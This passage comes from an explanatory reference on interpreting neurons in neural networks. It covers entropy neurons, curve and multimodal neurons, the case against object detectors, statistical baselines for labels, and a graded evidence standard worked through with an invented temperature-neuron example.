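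A list of the words a neuron promotes does not prove what the neuron does in a real task. Ahmad and colleagues selected neurons and other directions because they promoted or suppressed words to do with truth and falsity. Some of these had no effect on true-or-false answers, and others worked against the correct answer. One neuron in Llama suppressed "lie" and "lying" but worked slightly against the correct answer. Output labels are also poorly suited to anything that is hard to express as a list of words, such as a token's position in the text.

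### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Entropy neurons are a good example of an effect that neither an input label nor a list of words would describe well. They make a language model more or less confident while rarely changing its top choice. This is much like the sampling setting called temperature, which has nothing to do with degrees. To apply that setting, software divides every word's score by the same number T before turning the scores into probabilities:

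probability of a word = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all words.

Suppose three words have scores of 4, 2 and 0.

| Setting (invented) | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| T = 2 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

The first word remains the most likely, but the model gives it a lower probability. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so it rises in this example.

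Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), worked out how a neuron can have a similar effect. Just before a model calculates its word scores, a normalisation step divides the token's list of numbers by how much those numbers vary. Entropy neurons add large values in directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero, so these values barely affect any word's score directly. But they increase the variation, so the normalisation shrinks everything else in the list and all the scores move closer together.

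The researchers noticed such neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small because they had unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the word scores. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons were probably doing something useful. Their output went almost entirely into about 12 of the 768 independent directions in the token's list of numbers.

To test this explanation, the researchers fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's error. They then repeated the ablation while keeping the amount of normalisation constant. Keeping it constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the ablation's effect for the six entropy neurons they examined, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in models from four other families, including LLaMA2 7B.

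The researchers also studied what these neurons do when a passage repeats earlier text. Language models tend to predict that the repetition will continue, and can be confidently wrong when it doesn't. The entropy neurons made the models less confident, which limits the penalty for such mistakes. An input label such as "repeated text" might correctly describe when one of these neurons is active, but a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the neuron helps the model copy the text.

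Vocabulary projection would also miss the effect, because the neuron's direction hardly favours any word. An interchange intervention would miss it too if the researcher checked only whether the top answer changed. A researcher who finds that a neuron has no effect on the answer should therefore also check whether the probabilities have become more or less spread out.

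## How much evidence it takes to call a neuron a concept detector

Researchers often call a neuron a detector on much less evidence than the word implies. Network Dissection counts a neuron as a detector at an IoU of just 0.04. Strictly, a concept detector responds to every instance of a concept and to nothing else, and few published claims have good evidence for both. The best-documented case in an image network involves a simple concept, curves.

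### Curve detectors

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which seemed to respond to curves at a different angle. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They made four claims: that curves themselves cause the response, that each neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, that it has no unrelated second meaning, and that the ten neurons together cover every angle.

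Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, list seven kinds of evidence for these neurons. Each makes a different alternative explanation less likely.

| Evidence | Result | What it argues against |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | The images always showed curves, even when the researchers rewarded variety | A second meaning as strong as the first |
| Photographs from the whole activation range | Clear curves at the top, flatter or tilted ones lower down | A pattern that holds only for top examples |
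| Drawn curves | Strong responses near one angle, on many backgrounds | A response to some object that contains curves |
| Rotated photographs | As one neuron's response fades, the next one's begins | Ten unrelated neurons |
| Incoming weights | Input comes mainly from simpler line and curve neurons | A different main cause of the response |
| Outgoing weights | Later neurons for circles and spirals use the signal | A signal that the network ignores |
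| Circuit rebuilt by hand | The copy behaves much like the original | A misreading of the weights |

The researchers examined neuron 3b:379 most closely. Many of the photographs that activated it most showed clocks, so "clocks" was a possible label. The researchers generated images from the contribution of each neuron in the previous layer (its activation times its weight) and saw that 3b:379 was responding to the curves in the photographs.

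Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. The groups separated well by activation, but Cammarata had labelled many images that weakly activated the neuron as unrelated. Visualizations of what contributed to the activations suggested that many of these images contained faint curves. Cammarata could easily have missed them, since looking at hundreds of curves had started to cause afterimages. This explanation is plausible, but it uses the network's internals to overrule a blind judgment, so it isn't independent evidence.

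The evidence is weakest on whether the neuron responds to all curves. It is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images classified as curves seemed to produce little or no activation. The researchers attribute this partly to labelling errors and don't report what share of curves activate the neuron. Instead, they measure how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average activation. An activation of 10 on 1% of images contributes as much as an activation of 1 on 10% of images. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the activation of 3b:379.

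Drawn curves help test whether a neuron detects curves, because the researchers know exactly what each drawing contains. Some drawings activated the neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. When the researchers gradually rounded a sharp corner into an arc, the response grew stronger. But tiny changes in angle or curvature could change the activation greatly, so the neuron is less dependable than the word "detector" suggests.

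The ten neurons also leave gaps at some angles, and neurons that respond to two curves at once help fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve features that can't be seen in single neurons. The labelled neurons therefore account for only part of the network's curve detection.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

A curve neuron receives signals from simpler curve neurons in the previous layer through a small grid of weights. Olah and colleagues report that if a simpler neuron is tuned to a similar angle, its weights are positive along the path of the curve and negative or close to zero elsewhere. A short curve on that path therefore adds to the activation if it points in the right direction. Simpler neurons tuned to the opposite angle have negative weights along the same path, so they reduce the activation.

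To test their understanding of how curve neurons work, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, wrote the weights for new curve neurons by hand instead of training them. These neurons responded to drawn curves with many angles and radii approximately as the trained ones did.

The working copy of the curve neurons is unusually strong evidence, because a vague or mistaken account of the weights would probably not have produced it. It shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to detect curves, but not that the original neurons do nothing else. The original circuit has many small weights that the researchers don't understand, and the copy was less robust to colour and texture. The evidence that the network uses the curve neurons comes mainly from their outgoing weights, which show that later neurons receive the signal but not how much the final classification depends on it.

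### People and places in CLIP

Defining what counts as an instance of "Spider-Man" is much harder than defining what counts as a curve. Goh, Olah and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond to photographs of a subject, drawings of it and images of its written name (*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2021). The Spider-Man neuron responds to the costumed hero, comics and the word "spider". The researchers judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% uninterpretable. With so small a sample, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

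"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" labelled about 650 images from across the activation range of a neuron for Donald Trump. Of the images that activated the neuron above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump, a broader category than images showing him. The neuron also responded, though more weakly, to colleagues such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

These figures show the share of images at each activation level that fit the label, but not the share of Trump images that activate the neuron. Trump images that failed to activate it would be hard to find among the huge number of images with activations near zero. So the researchers also collected photographs of 11 public figures speaking at microphones and compared the neuron's typical activation for each person. Activation was highest for Trump, and the others ranked roughly by how closely people would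 associate them with him.

For another neuron, the label would depend on which range of activations was examined. The neuron responded most strongly to flags and country names from East Africa and to the word "Ghana", though Ghana is in West Africa. At medium activations, which are far more common, it seemed to respond mostly to people's ethnicity, so a label based on the strongest activations would miss what it usually responds to.

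Goh and colleagues avoid the term "concept neuron" because it might encourage people to read too much into these neurons. They compare the neurons to topics, which include whatever tends to appear together. On this view, the Trump neuron's response to Pence is part of what it represents, so "Donald Trump" is too narrow a label.

There is some evidence that CLIP uses these neurons. For each of several emotion words, the researchers found the image neuron that contributed most and raised its activation on a blank image, which increased CLIP's score for that word. They also found that a neuron for piggy banks responded to dollar signs, and that adding dollar signs to photographs of other things made CLIP classify 36.4% of those photographs as piggy banks. The second result is weaker evidence about the neuron, because adding symbols to a photograph changes many neurons at once. *Multimodal Neurons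 in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that altering similar neurons in a language model can remove concepts from its image captions.

### The case against object detectors

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied a much stricter test to late layers of AlexNet, in which a perfect detector must respond more to every photograph of one class than to any photograph from another class. They recorded how 5,210 hidden units responded to 721,536 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and found no perfect detectors.

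Their main example is a unit that seemed to detect Monarch butterflies.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of its top 60 photographs that show Monarchs | 0.98 |
| Selectivity, using the formula of Morcos and colleagues | 0.92 |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
| Share of Monarch photographs that are among the top 60 | 0.05 |
| Share of photographs above the best threshold that show Monarchs | about 0.01 |

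The hit rate is the share of Monarch photographs for which the unit is above a threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for all other photographs. The gap between them can be large even if nearly all the photographs above the threshold show something else, because only 1,241 of the 721,536 photographs show Monarchs. If the unit is above the threshold for 94% of Monarch photographs and 12% of the others, that gives about 1,170 photographs of Monarchs and 86,000 of other things.

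A stricter threshold has the opposite problem. If only the top 60 photographs count as active, 59 of them show Monarchs, but the threshold excludes the other 1,182 Monarch photographs, including 72 that don't activate the unit at all. Earlier researchers called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top images showed the same object, a standard this unit easily meets.

The selectivity formula can mislead in a different way because it compares averages. A unit that responds to a single photograph of a dog and nothing else has a selectivity of 1 for dogs. A unit that responds strongly to everything but always slightly more to dogs has a selectivity close to 0, although its activations perfectly separate dogs from everything else. One real unit had a selectivity of 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among the photographs that activated it most was orangutans.

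Network Dissection's labels didn't do much better. The GoogLeNet unit with the highest IoU for buses had an average activation of 72.5 on photographs of buses and 22.8 on other photographs, but none of the 100 photographs that activated it most came from a bus class.

Some units do meet the strict standard. Jeffrey Bowers, one of the researchers, had earlier found units in small recurrent networks that perfectly separated one letter or word from all others. They appeared when the network had to remember several words at once, but not when it learned words one at a time. Bowers and colleagues suggest that dedicated units keep the words in memory from blending together. The image networks are also much larger, which could be another reason for the difference in results.

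### Possible replies

A poor detector of one concept may be a good detector of another. Gale and colleagues suggest that the Monarch unit responds to unknown features that are more common in photographs of Monarchs. A unit that perfectly detected an orange-and-black pattern, for example, would miss Monarchs with folded wings and respond to other things with the same colours. A few months earlier, Olah and colleagues had complained that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that is highly correlated with an object. If the Monarch unit does respond to other features, hidden units could still have meanings, but the label "Monarch butterfly" would be wrong. This explanation needs its own evidence, because an unknown feature could be proposed in place of almost any failed label.

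Counting false alarms may also overstate their importance. At the best threshold for the Monarch unit, a weak response to a flower counts the same as a strong response to a butterfly, although the strong response has more influence on later layers. This was the reason for measuring contributions to the curve neuron's average activation. A fair defence of the Monarch unit would need the same measurement.

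The false-alarm counts for buses are probably too high as well. ImageNet gives each photograph only one class, so a street scene that contains a bus can be counted as having no bus.

Another reply is that imperfect units can still be useful. An ablation study by Bolei Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that removing the units most selective for a class tended to reduce accuracy on that class more than on others. Gale and colleagues accept this result but argue that it doesn't make the units object detectors. They are right that a unit can be useful without being a detector.

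The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the strongest evidence for detectors concerns simple shapes in early layers, while the strongest evidence against them concerns whole objects in late layers.

### Three baselines

A score means little without knowing what a less interesting explanation would achieve.

A researcher can test whether a label such as "temperature" is specific to one neuron by scoring it on every neuron in the layer. If dozens of them do about as well, the label may be true of the original neuron, but calling it "the temperature neuron" would be misleading. The sentiment neuron had this problem, since 100 randomly chosen neurons often predicted sentiment better than it did.

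A language model neuron labeled "stated temperatures" may only be responding to the characters "°C". To check, the researcher can compare the label with a simple rule, "the text contains °C". If the rule predicts the neuron's activations as well as the label does, there is no evidence yet that the neuron responds to meaning. The inputs must include cases where the label and the rule give different predictions, such as "twenty below", which states a temperature without using "°C".

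Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features scored about as well when the underlying transformer had random weights as when it had been trained. Text has plenty of structure before a network processes it. A neuron with random weights can respond strongly to "°C" because the numbers that represent this token happen to align with its weights. If a label scores no better than labels from an untrained copy of the network, the score isn't evidence that the network learned the concept.

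### The best of 10,000 unrelated neurons

Searching a whole layer for a neuron that matches a concept will always turn up something. Suppose none of the 10,000 neurons in a layer has anything to do with the concept, and a researcher measures each one's correlation with it on n inputs. Chance alone spreads these correlations around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The highest of 10,000 such values is typically about 3.85 standard deviations above zero, so

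best correlation by chance ≈ 3.85 / √n.

| Number of inputs | Best correlation among 10,000 unrelated neurons |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 |

With 1,000 inputs, the best unrelated neuron reaches a correlation of about 0.12 by chance. That is comparable to the averages of 0.09 to 0.16 for labels of image neurons in the study by Oikarinen and colleagues, although chance correlations are much smaller with the 50,000 images used there. Searching over concepts as well raises the best chance correlation further, to about 0.17 for the 10 million pairs formed by 1,000 concepts and 10,000 neurons.

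These figures apply only when neither the concept nor the activations are very rare. Suppose instead that only two of the 1,000 inputs fit the concept and each neuron is active on two inputs. An unrelated neuron then has about a 0.4% chance of being active on at least one input that fits, so about 40 of the 10,000 neurons will be. Each of these will have a correlation of about 0.5 with the concept.

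Researchers can remove this effect by choosing the neuron on one set of inputs and measuring its correlation again on another. An unrelated neuron that scored 0.12 on the first 1,000 inputs will on average score zero on the next 1,000, and will usually fall between −0.06 and 0.06. A neuron that is related to the concept will probably score only a little lower the second time. Testing on new inputs also removes the effect when someone has revised a label to fit the errors on a particular set.

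Fresh inputs from the same source still can't reveal a problem with the source itself, such as the one behind the illusion in BERT.

### What statistics can guarantee

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) worked out how far a label's measured score can be from its true score, meaning its score on unlimited data of the same kind. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, because it searches for a concept that matches a neuron instead of a network that matches a human concept. This lets them use results about how well a trained model will do on new data.

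For accuracy, with probability 1 − δ, the error for every concept on the list is at most

margin = √(ln(2 × number of concepts / δ) / (2 × number of inputs)).

With 1,000 concepts, 50,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.01. Each measured score could be off by that much, so the true score of the label with the highest measured score is at most 0.02 below that of the best label on the list.

IoU depends only on inputs that fit the label or activate the neuron. In the invented scoring example, the label "stated temperature" had an IoU of 0.43, but only 350 of the 100,000 passages fitted the label or activated the neuron. If the label came from a list of 1,000, the margin of error is 0.12, so the true IoU could be from 0.31 to 0.55. AUC is even less certain for rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 images show the concept, AUC's margin of error is 0.33.

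Accuracy has the smallest margin, but it is almost useless for scoring rare concepts. The guarantee covers only sampling error, not whether the score measures the right thing.

It also covers only a search over concepts for a single neuron. The same reasoning extends to a search over both neurons and concepts if the researcher replaces the number of concepts with the number of neuron-concept pairs. For 10 million pairs, the accuracy margin grows only from 0.010 to 0.014, so a large dataset can support a wide search.

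Yan and colleagues also measured how stable labels are. They drew 100 datasets from the original one, picking inputs at random and allowing repeats, and labelled the neuron on each. They listed the most common labels until these covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. On ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, whose labels included "fostering" and "bibliographic".

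Reporting a set of possible labels is more honest than reporting a single one, and the researchers derive a minimum probability that the set contains the right label. But they assume that the right label is on the list and scores higher than every other label by some fixed amount. If the right label were "stated temperature" and the list omitted it, all 100 runs could still return "hot or cold weather". The researchers also treat the runs as independent, although all of them reuse the same inputs.

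### A graded standard

"Detector" is too strong a word for most labelled neurons, but leaving them unlabelled would discard useful evidence. The grades below match the wording of a claim to the evidence for it. Each grade also requires the evidence for the grades before it. The grades are this reference's synthesis, not an established standard.

| Grade | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its top examples share X | People who don't know which sets are random find X in the top examples |
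| 2 | It responds to X | On fresh data, inputs with X activate it more than similar inputs without X, by more than the baselines |
| 3 | It responds mainly to X | Inputs with X account for more than half of its total activation, and near misses rarely activate it |
| 4 | It detects X | At one stated threshold, most inputs with X activate it and most active inputs have X, including unusual cases; no simpler or narrower label does as well |
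| 5 | It detects X and is used for X | Changing its activation within the normal range changes the output as the label predicts, and control changes don't |

The fourth grade adapts a suggestion from Gale and colleagues that it might be reasonable to call a unit a detector if its hits outnumber both its misses and its false alarms. This standard is much weaker than "all and only", so anyone who calls a unit a detector should also report its precision and recall. A claim should name the kinds of data it covers. Evidence that the network uses the unit can also support a weaker claim, such as "responds to X and is used for X", because a network can rely on an imperfect signal.

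The published evidence supports only the second grade for the Monarch unit. It supports the third for the curve neuron 3b:379, if imperfect curves count as curves. That neuron may well meet the fourth, but we can't tell without knowing what share of curves in photographs activate it. It is fair to say that it "detects" drawn curves near its preferred angle.

### What the temperature neuron's results allow

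In the invented scoring example, the label "stated temperature" fitted 300 passages, but the neuron activated on only 150 of them. It had as many misses as hits, so it doesn't quite qualify as a detector. If the researcher finds that 120 of the misses give the temperature in kelvin or entirely in words, narrowing the label to "temperatures in figures with °C or °F" excludes those passages and raises the F1 from 0.60 to 0.79.

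The researcher changed the label to fit these passages, so the new score needs checking on fresh ones. The neuron is active on 210 of another 100,000 passages, which include medical notes and product manuals. The narrower label fits 190 of the 100,000, and the neuron is active on 144 of those.

| Comparison on fresh passages (invented) | F1 |
|---|---|
| Temperature neuron, original label | 0.58 |
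| Temperature neuron, narrower label | 0.72 |
| Best other neuron in the layer, narrower label | 0.31 |
| Best neuron in an untrained copy, narrower label | 0.24 |
| Temperature neuron, word match: digits followed by °C or °F | 0.72 |

The narrower label keeps most of its score and clearly beats the other neurons, but it ties with the word match because both pick out the same passages. So these results don't show that the neuron responds to the meaning of the text. The earlier tracking test gives some evidence that it does. The neuron had almost the same activation for 20 °C and 68 °F, and a higher one for 40 °C and 104 °F, while a word match would treat all four the same.

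For the fifth grade of evidence, the researcher can use the earlier interchange interventions, in which swapping the neuron's activation changed 12 of 18 clothing choices as predicted but none of 42 unit conversions. Suppose that in a control, swapping the activations of randomly chosen neurons changes at most one clothing choice.

| Proposed wording | Do the invented results allow it? |
|---|---|
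| Responds to stated temperatures | Yes |
| Detects stated temperatures | No, it misses kelvin and temperatures in words |
| Detects temperatures in figures with °C or °F | Yes: 76% of the passages that fit activate it, and 69% of the passages that activate it fit |
| Tracks temperature | Only with the range stated, because the activation hardly rises above 40 °C |
| Is used to process temperatures | No, unit conversion didn't depend on it |
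| Is used to choose between warm and light clothing | Yes, for the prompts tested |

The full label would be "detects temperatures written as numerals with °C or °F, with activation rising mainly up to about 40 °C; used in choosing between warm and light clothing". It is much longer than "temperature neuron", but a reader can use it to predict that the neuron will respond to "Set the smoker to 225 °F" and probably not to "Nitrogen boils at 77 K".
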